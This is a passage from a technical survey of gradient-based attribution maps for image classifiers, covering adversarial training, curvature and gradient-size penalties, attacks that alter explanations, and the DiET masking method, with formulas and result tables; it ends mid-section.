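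Mask shape probably doesn't explain the positive scores, because they stayed positive when half of each image was kept, a setting in which the shapes of the top and bottom masks reveal the same amount about the class. The scores are good evidence that robust gradients mark pixels informative about the label, but these may not be the pixels the robust model relies on.

The BlockMNIST results are clearer. Robust models were as accurate as standard ones, at 99.99%, but their gradient maps highlighted only the digit, not the null block. This also held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits together. Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion stopped highlighting the null block too, and only LRP still highlighted it on the ResNet-18. Occlusion uses no derivatives, so its improvement suggests that the network itself had become less sensitive to the null block.

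On the four ordinary datasets, by contrast, the robust models were less accurate on unaltered images than the standard models.

### Sharper and sparser maps

Researchers had noticed the cleaner maps before anyone tested them in this way. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) credits Tsipras and colleagues with first observing that the gradients of robust models look more meaningful to people. Etmann and colleagues found in 2019 that these gradients align more closely with the image, and justified this theoretically for linear classifiers. In the same year, Zhang and Zhu found that robust models' maps were sparser and followed the shapes and contours of objects.

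In 2020, Chalasani and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same score and close to 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero score. In the ten-coordinate example, the gradient of f1 has a Gini index of 0.5 and the gradient of f2 has one of 0.9. A gradient that marked only one coordinate, but the wrong one, would also have a Gini index of 0.9, so a sparse map isn't necessarily correct.

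### Why the gradients improve

The newest explanation concerns sparsity. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer, using a close relative of adversarial training. They let the amount of data and the width of the network grow while the budget and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. In that limit, they prove, training selects from the most accurate classifiers one that minimises

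average of Σ|∂f/∂xᵢ| + α × (complexity of f)

where α depends on how strong the penalty on the weights is compared with the budget. Penalising a sum of absolute values tends to set many of the values to zero, which statisticians have long used to select variables. In the example above, the sum is 5 for f1 and 2 for f2, while the complexity term favours f1.

The proof covers only two classes and one hidden layer, but experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet are consistent with it. Even small perturbation budgets made the gradients sparser, with little loss of accuracy. Limiting the perturbation's overall length instead of the change per coordinate did not increase sparsity. But some of the robust BlockMNIST models that ignored the null block were trained with a limit on overall length, so sparsity can't be the only reason leakage disappears.

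*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) offers a geometric explanation. A decision boundary is the surface where two classes tie for the highest score, and its normal vector points straight across it, in the direction that changes the label fastest. For a linear model with two classes, the gradient is always normal to the boundary. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, so the gradient at an image may be normal only to the boundary that the image's own piece would form if it were extended, and not to any real boundary of the network.

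Wang and colleagues prove that this error is small if the gradient changes slowly. If the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved, and the nearest boundary point x′ is close enough for that limit to apply, the gradient at x differs from the boundary's normal by at most λ × ‖x − x′‖. On CIFAR-10, this difference averaged 59.9 for a standard ResNet-50 and 1.23 for a robust one. On ImageNet, it averaged 8.48 for the standard model and between 0.41 and 2.25 for robust models, depending on the attack used in training.

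These falls in distance may exaggerate the improvement. Lunk and colleagues found that robust training makes gradients smaller, and shrinking two vectors by the same factor reduces the distance between them without changing the angle. Measuring the angle would be a better test. Wang and colleagues also compared the maps with boxes drawn around the objects in 1,500 ImageNet images. Robust training raised the share of a plain gradient's attribution inside the box from 47% to 60%, but the overlap between the box and the positively scored pixels stayed at 0.33.

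Srinivas and colleagues explain the improvement using the data manifold, which is formed by the directions in which real images vary. Most changes to a photograph, such as adding random specks, lead off the manifold. They prove that a network's gradient lies mostly along the manifold if and only if the network is much less sensitive to tiny off-manifold changes than to other changes. This follows almost directly from the definition of a gradient, so the explanation depends on why robust training would reduce sensitivity to off-manifold changes in particular. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a network's output must change along the manifold to distinguish the classes, but that the network can ignore changes in other directions without classifying images less well.

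In one experiment with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) was used to estimate the manifold. As robust training became stronger, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. At intermediate strength, the gradients looked most like those of an image generator, so stronger training doesn't always give a better attribution map.

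Gradients that look like an image generator's don't necessarily mark what is informative about the label, because a generator also has to model the background. Srinivas and colleagues addressed this more directly in a separate experiment, where they added a letter "A" that carried no information about the label to MNIST images. The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the difference considerably.

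The manifold explanation doesn't fully account for leakage, at least if the manifold means the directions in which the whole dataset varies. In the ten-coordinate example, the data vary along all five signal coordinates, and f1's gradient lies entirely within them. f2's ability to ignore small changes explains the difference between f1 and f2.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed a simpler reason in 2019 for why adversarial training makes attribution maps look better. Standard networks use some patterns that predict the label but that an attacker can destroy with an invisible change. Robust networks can't depend on these patterns, so they use features that people can see. If this is right, the maps look better partly because the network relies on different features.

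### A test of sparsity, stability and removal

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of adversarial training. They compared standard and adversarially trained networks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. They also tested a third version that smooths the network's internal features during adversarial training.

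To do this, they added a small block after the first stage of the network. If A is the set of feature maps at that point, the block outputs

A + Conv(G(A))

where G blurs each feature map slightly and Conv is a learned mixture of the blurred maps. Adding the original A keeps the fine detail available to later layers. The aim is to remove sudden local changes in the features, which can make the input gradient fluctuate.

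The table gives the results in the order standard, robust, robust with smoothing. The researchers scored the maps on 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90.9, 80.5, 80.8 | 89.9, 79.9, 80.3 | 96.3, 70.8, 66.6 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 4.8, 54.3, 53.9 | 9.5, 67.7, 66.8 | 1.6, 12.2, 13.5 |
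| Sparsity of plain gradients (Gini) | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 |
| Output-side instability of plain gradients (lower is better) | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |
| Removal score, plain gradients (higher is better) | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.19 |
| Removal score, Integrated Gradients | 0.42, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.28 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.38 |

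Adversarial training made the plain gradient maps much sparser on the first two datasets but barely changed their scores on the removal test, which fills in missing pixels using ROAD's method. On all three datasets, Integrated Gradients on the standard network scored higher than plain gradients on either robust network. By this measure, changing the attribution method helped more than changing the training, and it did not reduce accuracy.

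Comparing removal scores between networks can be misleading, because one network may lose accuracy faster than another when any pixels are removed, regardless of the quality of the attribution map. Scoring a random pixel ranking on each network would show how much of the difference comes from the map.

The ImageNette result is also a poor guide to how much adversarial training must reduce accuracy. The network lost 25.5 points of accuracy and still classified only 12.2% of images correctly under attack. The training budget was only 1/255 per coordinate, and Lunk and colleagues found that small budgets reduced accuracy only slightly. Bhusal and colleagues used a step of 2/255, twice the budget, so nearly every step moved each coordinate to one end of its allowed range. Different settings might have reduced accuracy less.

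The results on stability point in two directions. When the researchers added random noise to an image without changing the prediction, the robust networks' maps changed less than the standard networks' maps. But output-side stability became worse. That measure finds the nearby image with the largest value of

(relative change in the map) ÷ (change in the logits)

A high value means that the map can change a lot while the output hardly changes.

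Robust training may raise this value even if it makes the maps steadier. Suppose a small change to an image alters a standard network's map by 10% and its logits by 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives a value of 0.2. If the same change alters a robust network's map by only 5% and its logits by 0.1, the value is 0.5. Sparse maps raise the value further, because the measure divides by the original pixel scores, and a tiny change to a score near zero is a large relative change. Bhusal and colleagues describe a trade-off between sparsity and stability, but some of that trade-off may come from the measure.

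Smoothing recovered some of the lost output-side stability on Fashion MNIST and ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. It also raised the removal score for plain gradients on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19, though this may overstate the improvement because Song and colleagues found that removal tests favour smooth maps. Accuracy fell by another 4.2 points.

### Trust and correctness

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps from all three networks for 20 images, without knowing which network produced which map. They scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

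| Rating | Standard | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the robust network's and 15% the standard network's. Some described the standard maps as too noisy and the robust ones as sharper but incomplete.

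This is good evidence that people prefer the cleaner maps, but the students could not know which pixels a network had used. They also trusted the robust networks more, even though the standard networks were about ten points more accurate on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets the images came from. A doctor who used such maps to choose between two classifiers could easily choose the less accurate one.

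### A map of a different model

The main objection to this fix is that it replaces the model that needed explaining. If a hospital wants to know why its current classifier labelled a scan as diseased, training a robust classifier and computing its attribution map doesn't answer the question, because the two classifiers may rely on different features.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) tested twenty adversarially trained models on five benchmarks and found that they relied on image backgrounds more than standard models did. The effect was stronger when training had limited the overall size of the perturbation than when it had limited the change to each coordinate.

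Their analysis of linear models explains why. Suppose a camel's shape x₁ and the sand x₂ both equal 1 in camel photographs. The scores x₁ and 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ then both equal 1. An attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε can lower the first score by ε but the second by only 0.71ε, so using the sand as well makes the model safer. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can lower either score by ε, so the sand gives no advantage. But if the sand's signal is twice as strong, so that x₂ = 2, the model can use 0.5x₂ alone, which this attacker can lower by only 0.5ε.

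A bright marker printed on an X-ray is also a strong signal, so adversarial training could make a network depend on it more. A clean map that highlighted the marker would be right about the robust network, but it could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that the standard network depends on the marker too. If only the standard network uses a faint pattern, the robust network's map would leave it out, and a developer would have no reason to look for it.

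The objection is weaker on BlockMNIST, where the digit is the only informative part of the image and both kinds of network have to use it. It also doesn't apply to anyone willing to deploy the robust model, since the map then explains the model in use. They have to decide whether a clearer map and protection against attacks are worth the loss of accuracy and the extra computation.

For someone who has to keep the original network, Wang and colleagues suggest using its decision boundary. They compute Integrated Gradients along the line from the nearest misclassified point they can find to the image, instead of starting from a black image. On a standard ResNet-50, this modestly raised the share of attribution inside the object's bounding box, from 50% to 54%. On a robust ResNet-50, the share rose from 65% to 74%.

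Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget makes the gradients sparser while keeping accuracy close to that of a standard model. But the two models may still rely on different features, even if their accuracy is similar. If the sand and the camel's shape predict the label equally well, a network can switch from one to the other without any change in accuracy.

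## Penalties on curvature and gradient size

Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs and produces cleaner gradient maps as a by-product. Other training methods constrain the gradient directly, limiting its size or how fast it changes as the image changes, mainly to make the maps more stable.

### How far a gradient can move

The Hessian H of a score S is the matrix of its second derivatives, with ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ in row i and column j. It shows how fast each part of the gradient changes as each input changes. If an image moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, the changes along the way add up to

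∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt

Multiplying a vector by a matrix can lengthen it by at most a certain factor, the matrix's spectral norm. If K is the largest spectral norm of H along the line, then

‖∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x)‖ ≤ K × ‖δ‖

The gradient therefore changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance moved.

The function S = x₁ + 20x₂² has one nonzero second derivative, which is 40. At (1, 0) the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so x₁ ranks first. At (0.95, 0.05) the output is still 1, but the gradient is (1, 2), so x₂ ranks first. The point moved by 0.071, so the bound allows the gradient to change by up to 40 × 0.071 ≈ 2.8, and it actually changes by 2. With 2x₂² in place of 20x₂², the second derivative would be 4 and the gradient at the second point would be (1, 0.2), so x₁ would still rank first.

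The bound can't be applied directly to a ReLU network, because the Hessian of a logit is zero inside each linear piece and undefined at the kinks between them. The gradient of ReLU(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, and no finite K allows for that jump. A penalty on the logit's curvature at the training images would be zero at nearly all of them, however much the gradient jumped nearby.

Researchers usually get round this by replacing ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it:

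softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

The second derivative of softplus never exceeds β/4. With β = 10, its gradient changes by only 0.05 between inputs of −0.01 and 0.01. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and this bound goes to infinity.

### Changing the map by changing the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that tiny changes to an image can drastically alter its attribution map while the prediction stays the same. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) made such a change to a photograph of a windflower. A standard network still classified the flower correctly, but only 0.1% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels in its Integrated Gradients map were the same as before.

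That attack scrambles the map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose what the new map should show. They used gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that minimises

‖map(x′) − target‖² + γ × ‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²

The first term makes the attribution map more like the target map, and the second keeps the network's outputs nearly unchanged. Minimising the first term requires second derivatives, so they ran the attack on a copy of the network with softplus activations, then tested the altered image on the original ReLU network.

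An attack on VGG-16 altered 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The changes were hard to see, and every image kept its predicted class. In one case, a photograph of a dog got the map of a photograph of a cat. Anders and Heo had to retrain the network to produce false maps, but this attack needs only access to the network and the ability to edit the image.

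Dombrowski and colleagues argue that curvature lets an attacker change the map while keeping the output constant. Such an attacker moves along the surface of inputs that give that output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it can turn sharply only where the surface bends sharply. For softplus networks, they prove an upper bound on this curvature proportional to the softplus parameter β. They therefore suggest computing the map on a softplus copy of the network with β around 1 and keeping the original network for prediction. This recovered the original maps, and the smoothed maps were also harder to attack directly.

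However, the smoothed map describes the copy, which may not behave like the original network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, switched the activations in a trained ResNet-50 to softplus with β = 1. Its maps became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy on the ten classes of ImageNette fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level. Anyone who uses this defence should check that the copy can still classify images.

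### Penalising the size of the gradient

The oldest remedy acts during training. In 2018 Ross and Doshi-Velez revived a penalty that Drucker and LeCun had proposed in 1992 for a different purpose, better accuracy on new data. With a squared length, the training loss becomes

L(x, y) + λ × ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Training has to differentiate this gradient with respect to the weights, which takes extra computation.

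Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested a penalty on gradient size in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The penalty cut the average gradient length from 19.7 to 8.9 and barely affected accuracy, but each pass through the training data took 270 seconds instead of 100.

Smaller gradients do not necessarily give steadier maps. Dividing S by ten divides both the gradient and the Hessian by ten, so the ranking of the pixels and the relative change in the map stay the same. But in this experiment the curvature fell by more than the gradient did. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this is because one part of the loss's Hessian is a product of logit gradients, so halving those gradients reduces that part to about a quarter.

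### Penalising attributions

Chen and colleagues penalise Integrated Gradients scores. Let IG(x, x′) be the scores for the change in loss between an image x and a slightly altered version x′. One of their two training losses is

L(x, y) + λ × max over x′ of Σ|IGᵢ(x, x′)|

where x′ can be any image within a fixed budget of x. The absolute values matter. Suppose that altering the sky raises the loss by 5 and altering the sand lowers it by 5. The scores add up to zero, but their absolute values add up to 10. By completeness, the plain sum equals the total change in loss, so penalising it with λ = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, which would miss this cancellation. Approximating the integral by a single gradient at x gives the gradient-size penalty instead.

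The other version applies the penalty on top of adversarial training:

max over x′ of [L(x′, y) + β × Σ|IGᵢ(x, x′)|]

where β is now the strength of the penalty. The table shows what percentage of the top-ranked pixels were still top-ranked after Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. The top-ranked pixels are the first 1,000 for the flowers and the first 100 for the other datasets.

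| Dataset | Standard | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6 (99.2) | 62.6 (98.4) | 72.5 (98.3) |
| Fashion MNIST | 39.0 (90.9) | 46.1 (85.7) | 72.1 (85.4) |
| Traffic signs | 54.2 (98.6) | 68.9 (97.6) | 74.0 (95.7) |
| Flowers | 8.1 (86.8) | 55.9 (83.8) | 66.3 (82.4) |

Adding the penalty clearly improves on adversarial training alone, most of all on Fashion MNIST. But these maps were made with Integrated Gradients, so they are only indirect evidence about plain gradients.

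Training with this method is also hard. Each step has to search for the worst x′ and compute second derivatives. With the simpler loss on MNIST, the ordinary loss ended at about 1 while the sum of absolute scores was still between 10 and 20, so the optimiser had done little to reduce that sum. Training was very unstable for deeper networks.

Chen and colleagues think the penalty may help to remove spurious correlations, because attributions to them should be unreliable. That seems doubtful for strong cues. For example, a bright hospital marker in the same corner of every positive X-ray could easily produce a very stable attribution map.

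### Softplus, weight decay and a Hessian penalty

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, build the smoothing into training. Their most direct method adds the curvature to the loss:

L + ζ × Σ‖H(x)‖²

The sum runs over the training images, and ‖H‖² is the sum of the squares of all the second derivatives. ‖H‖ is at least as large as the spectral norm of H, so keeping ‖H‖ small also keeps K small.

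Computing H exactly would take one backward pass for every number in the image, or 3,072 passes for CIFAR-10. They estimate ‖H‖² instead:

1. draw a vector v of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution;
2. compute the gradient ∇S and its dot product with v, which is a single number;
3. differentiate that number with respect to the image, which gives Hv;
4. take the squared length of Hv.

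Averaged over random draws of v, this squared length equals ‖H‖². In the example with 20x₂², Hv is (0, 40v₂), and its squared length averages 1,600, or 40².

The other two methods are weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and a smaller β. Neither needs second derivatives. The paper proves that ‖H‖ can't exceed a sum of products of the layers' weight sizes, multiplied by the largest second derivative of the activation function. Both methods lower this limit. For ReLU networks, a separate bound adds up the possible jumps at the kinks between the two images. The size of the weights limits each jump, so weight decay helps there too.

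The researchers trained small networks on CIFAR-10, added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, and correlated the gradient maps from before and after adding the noise.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.75 | 0.32 |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.63 | 0.45 |
| Softplus (β = 10) | 85.61 | 0.34 |
| Softplus (β = 10), weight decay | 88.84 | 0.49 |
| Softplus (β = 10), weak Hessian penalty (ζ = 10⁻⁶) | 85.74 | 0.73 |
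| Softplus (β = 10), strong Hessian penalty (ζ = 10⁻²) | 80.07 | 0.94 |

The Hessian penalty produced most of the gain in stability, and a weak one left accuracy unchanged. Moderate weight decay on its own improved both accuracy and stability, but adding it to softplus and the weak Hessian penalty left the stability correlation at 0.73.

Random noise is a much easier test than a deliberate attack, which searches for the worst direction. The bound covers both, but the correlations measure only how the maps behave on average.

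### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas and colleagues wanted a measure of curvature that doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Their normalised curvature is

C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

where f is the loss, ‖H‖ is the spectral norm and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying f by ten leaves C practically unchanged. When f is roughly quadratic near x, moving a distance d changes the gradient by at most about d × C, as a fraction of its original length.

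They reduce C without ever computing a Hessian. They prove that the curvature of a whole network can't exceed a sum of terms, one per layer, that depend on each layer's curvature and on how much the layers stretch their inputs. They then limit these quantities layer by layer:

- A centred softplus, (1/β) log((1 + exp(βx))/2), replaces ReLU. As β approaches zero it becomes the straight line x/2, whereas ordinary softplus goes to infinity. Each layer learns its own β.
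- Dividing the weights of each convolutional or fully connected layer by their spectral norm stops the layer from stretching its input.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, gets a learned cap γ on its scaling factor.

The training loss then includes λ₁ × Σβ + λ₂ × Σ log γ, which takes almost no time to compute. Most of the extra training time comes from the spectral norms.

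The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The attack could change each image by a total length of 0.1.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 270.9 | 77.4 | 37.6 | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70.4 | 77.4 | 38.0 | 100 |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 39.7 | 160 |
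| Gradient-size penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 270 |
| Low-curvature and gradient-size penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 77.3 | 63.4 | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 63.8 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 500 |

Random noise in the images changed the combined version's gradients about a tenth as much as the standard network's, in line with the fall in curvature. The combined version was nearly as accurate under attack as an adversarially trained network and took 30% less time to train.

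Low curvature alone gave little protection against attacks, because the output can still change quickly when the gradient is large and steady. The table also makes the special architecture look less necessary, since the softplus and weight decay that Dombrowski and colleagues had recommended gave almost the same curvature with no extra training time. The special architecture was clearly better only when combined with the gradient-size penalty.

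### Flatter solutions from a higher learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that ordinary training can reduce curvature without a penalty if the learning rate is high enough. The learning rate η sets how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose the loss is ½aw², where w is the only weight and a is the curvature of the loss in w. One step changes w to (1 − ηa)w, which is closer to the minimum at 0 only if a is below 2/η. Training can therefore settle where the curvature is below 400 if η = 0.005, but only where it is below 4 if η = 0.5.

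This curvature is measured with respect to the weights, but it is related to curvature with respect to the image. A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, so a network whose output changes little when its weights change can't have an output that changes very much when its input changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine earlier theorems about both kinds of curvature to show that a higher learning rate should lower the input curvature on average. The proof assumes that training is close to its end and that a factor linking the two curvatures doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. It also ignores the logits' own curvature, on the grounds that it matters little when the network is confident. This justification is weak because the part of the Hessian that the proof keeps also shrinks as confidence rises.

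The experiments are more convincing. The researchers attacked the gradient maps of ImageNette images and measured sensitivity as the change in the map's direction, from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). Each cell gives the accuracy (%), then the sensitivity.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 77, 0.61 | 67, 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83, 0.10 | 73, 0.07 |
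| Gradient-size penalty | 84, 0.11 | 74, 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78, 0.21 | 68, 0.08 |

The high learning rate did about as well as the gradient-size penalty with roughly a quarter of the computation. The paper calls that penalty "explicit curvature regularization", but it penalises the squared length of the gradient. The transformer needed a lower learning rate for its last layer because a single high rate made training unstable.

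The results on smaller images were mixed. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the high learning rate reduced the sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.35 to 0.24, while the gradient-size penalty raised it to 0.57. For a small transformer on STL-10, the high learning rate made almost no difference.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline, which here was a ResNet-50 trained with a learning rate of 0.005. Srinivas and colleagues trained their standard ResNet-18 with an initial rate of 0.1. The set-ups differ, but many ordinary networks probably already have some of this benefit.

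### Stable maps that are wrong

A map can be perfectly stable and still mark the wrong features. The leaky function f1 from the ten-coordinate example is a sum, so its curvature is zero and its gradient is the same at every input. No attack on the input can change its map, which always marks four coordinates that contain nothing.

A curvature penalty would favour f1 over f2, the function that marks only the signal. The gradient of f2 rises from 0 to 2 as a coordinate passes 0.5, so any smoothed version of f2 has high curvature there. Adversarial training with a large enough perturbation budget favours f2, which suggests that curvature penalties do not simply produce the same maps with less computation.

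A gradient-size penalty slightly favours f2 over f1, because the squared length of the gradient at every training input is 4 for f2 and 5 for f1. It favours a function that saturates even more, which means that the function reaches its final value before the signal reaches full strength and then stays flat. Such a function classifies every training input correctly, but its gradient is zero at all of them, so it incurs no penalty and its map is blank.

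Most experiments on these penalties don't address this problem. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues measured only stability and accuracy. The main results of Srinivas and colleagues cover curvature, stability, accuracy and training time, and those of Mehrpanah and colleagues cover sensitivity, accuracy and the computation required. Chen and colleagues found that their maps looked more like what a person would mark, but they acknowledge that a robust attribution isn't necessarily correct.

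The evidence on adversarial training is mixed, since Bhusal and colleagues' removal scores for plain gradients hardly changed while Shah and colleagues' DiffROAR scores improved. Neither result can be assumed to apply to curvature penalties, because the two kinds of training treat f1 so differently.

Another reason for caution is that an attribution method can easily be stable if it depends little on the network's weights. On the standard CIFAR-10 network of Dombrowski and colleagues, the correlation between maps under noise was 0.78 for guided backpropagation and only 0.32 for plain gradients, but guided backpropagation failed the weight test.

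### What the stability scores measure

Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can trust a model whose attributions are brittle, but this is too strong when the attribution is a gradient. In the example with 20x₂², the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 2) are both correct at their own points, and the map changes because the function's sensitivity changes.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual scores count weaknesses of the network against the attribution method. If the network responds very differently to two images that look alike to a person, their attribution maps should differ. In one of their examples, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies.

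They propose to compare maps only between images that are close together and have similar logits for the predicted class:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ and |S(x′) − S(x)| ≤ δ

The score is the average distance between the attribution map of x and the maps of images with similar logits. An image generator trained separately for each x produces these images. This excludes images whose output differs greatly from that of x, but similar logits don't guarantee similar gradients. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.05) have the same output but different gradients, so the new score would still penalise the gradient even though it is correct at both points.

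Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, criticise claims that one network has more stable explanations than another. They fine-tuned three networks on chest X-rays and measured how much the regions highlighted before and after fine-tuning overlapped, where 1 means identical regions. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. InceptionV3 scored higher than DenseNet201 with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM (0.777 against 0.699), but lower with Grad-CAM++ (0.643 against 0.690). ResNet50V2 came last with both methods.

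The CIFAR-10 results of Mehrpanah and colleagues show a similar pattern for small changes to the input. A high learning rate made a ResNet-18's plain gradients steadier but its Integrated Gradients maps slightly less steady, with the maps' sensitivity rising from 0.11 to 0.14. Anyone who claims that a training method stabilises explanations therefore needs to name the attribution method.

The X-ray comparison measures a different kind of stability because the image stayed the same while the network changed. Fine-tuning may lead a network to use different evidence for the same diagnosis, in which case a faithful map should change.

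## Training models to withstand masking

Adversarial training and curvature penalties limit a network's response to tiny changes. Erasing part of an image is a large change, and when it alters the output, it is unclear whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar grey patch. Several researchers therefore train networks to keep their output steady when uninformative parts of the input are erased. If such a network's output changes after an erasure, the erased part probably mattered.

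### The smallest sufficient mask

Bhalla and colleagues built a training method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), on this idea. It aims to recover their split of each image into an informative signal and an uninformative distractor. They write the split as a mask m that is 1 on the signal and 0 elsewhere.

To find a mask, they erase pixels and measure how the output of a network f changes. Let q be a replacement image, such as plain grey, drawn from a distribution Q that doesn't depend on the image x. The attribution is the mask with the fewest 1s that satisfies

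average over q of |f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ q) − f(x)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Take the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.2x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement and ε = 0.1. The smallest mask keeps x₃ and either x₁ or x₂, because one of those two is enough to hold the output at 1.2. The mask is therefore a set of inputs that is sufficient for the prediction, and it can leave out an input that matters as much as one it keeps.

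Bhalla and colleagues state a theorem that this mask equals the signal under three conditions. The network must be robust to Q, meaning that no other replacement would give smaller masks on average. It must be Bayes-optimal, meaning that its outputs are the true probabilities of the labels given the image. The signal must be non-redundant, meaning that the smallest mask that preserves all the information about the label leaves no such information outside it.

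Many photographs probably don't meet the last condition. If the sand and the camel's shape each identify a camel perfectly, both belong to the signal, because the distractor can't carry information about the label. But either one is enough for the prediction, so the smallest sufficient mask keeps only one.

The proof also has a gap, because it shows that the masks are no larger than the signal on average but doesn't show that they are the signal. Bayes-optimality fixes a network's outputs only on images that occur in the data, and images with grey patches don't. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that a network classifies every real photograph perfectly. It also outputs "camel" for a plain grey image and "cow" for an image that is grey except for its top-left pixel. With grey as the replacement, the smallest mask is empty for every camel and a single corner pixel for every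 cow. No other replacement could give smaller masks, so the network meets both conditions, yet the masks miss the animals.

### Fitting the masks and the network in turn

Nobody knows the right masks for real photographs in advance, so DiET learns them together with the network. Call the original network f_b, the tuned copy f_v and the masked image x_s. The loss for the masks is

Σ mᵢ + λ₁ × |f_v(x) − f_v(x_s)|

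which favours small masks that leave the output unchanged. The loss for the network's weights is

|f_v(x) − f_v(x_s)| + λ₂ × |f_b(x) − f_v(x)|

Its first term makes the copy robust to the erasure, and its second keeps the copy close to the original. Both λ₁ and λ₂ were 1 in the experiments. The program:

1. starts with masks that keep everything and an exact copy of the original network;
2. holds the weights fixed and adjusts the masks until their loss stops falling;
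3. rounds the masks to zeros and ones, keeping fewer pixels each time;
4. holds the masks fixed and adjusts the weights;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4.

During tuning, masked pixels are replaced with a uniform colour drawn at random around the dataset's average colour. Each cell of the mask covers a block of pixels. Neither loss uses the labels. In one test, Bhalla and colleagues tuned a digit classifier on only 1,500 unlabelled images. With 90% of the pixels masked, the classifier was 96.2% accurate, compared with 97.7% after tuning on the full training set.

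### Overlap with planted signals

The researchers tested DiET on three datasets, using ResNet-18 networks that were more than 96% accurate. Hard MNIST places a large digit, which is the signal, at random on a coloured background with smaller digits and patches of noise. The second dataset consists of chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia", with a barely visible patch of noise added to every normal one. When the researchers moved the patch to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so the network relied on the patch alone. The third is a subset of the CelebA face photographs, labelled by hair colour, with no ground truth for which pixels the network relies on.

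The overlap score compares the n pixels that the signal covers with the n pixels that an attribution method ranks highest. It is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The last two columns give the scores for networks that the researchers had first trained to have false gradient maps, using Heo and colleagues' approach.

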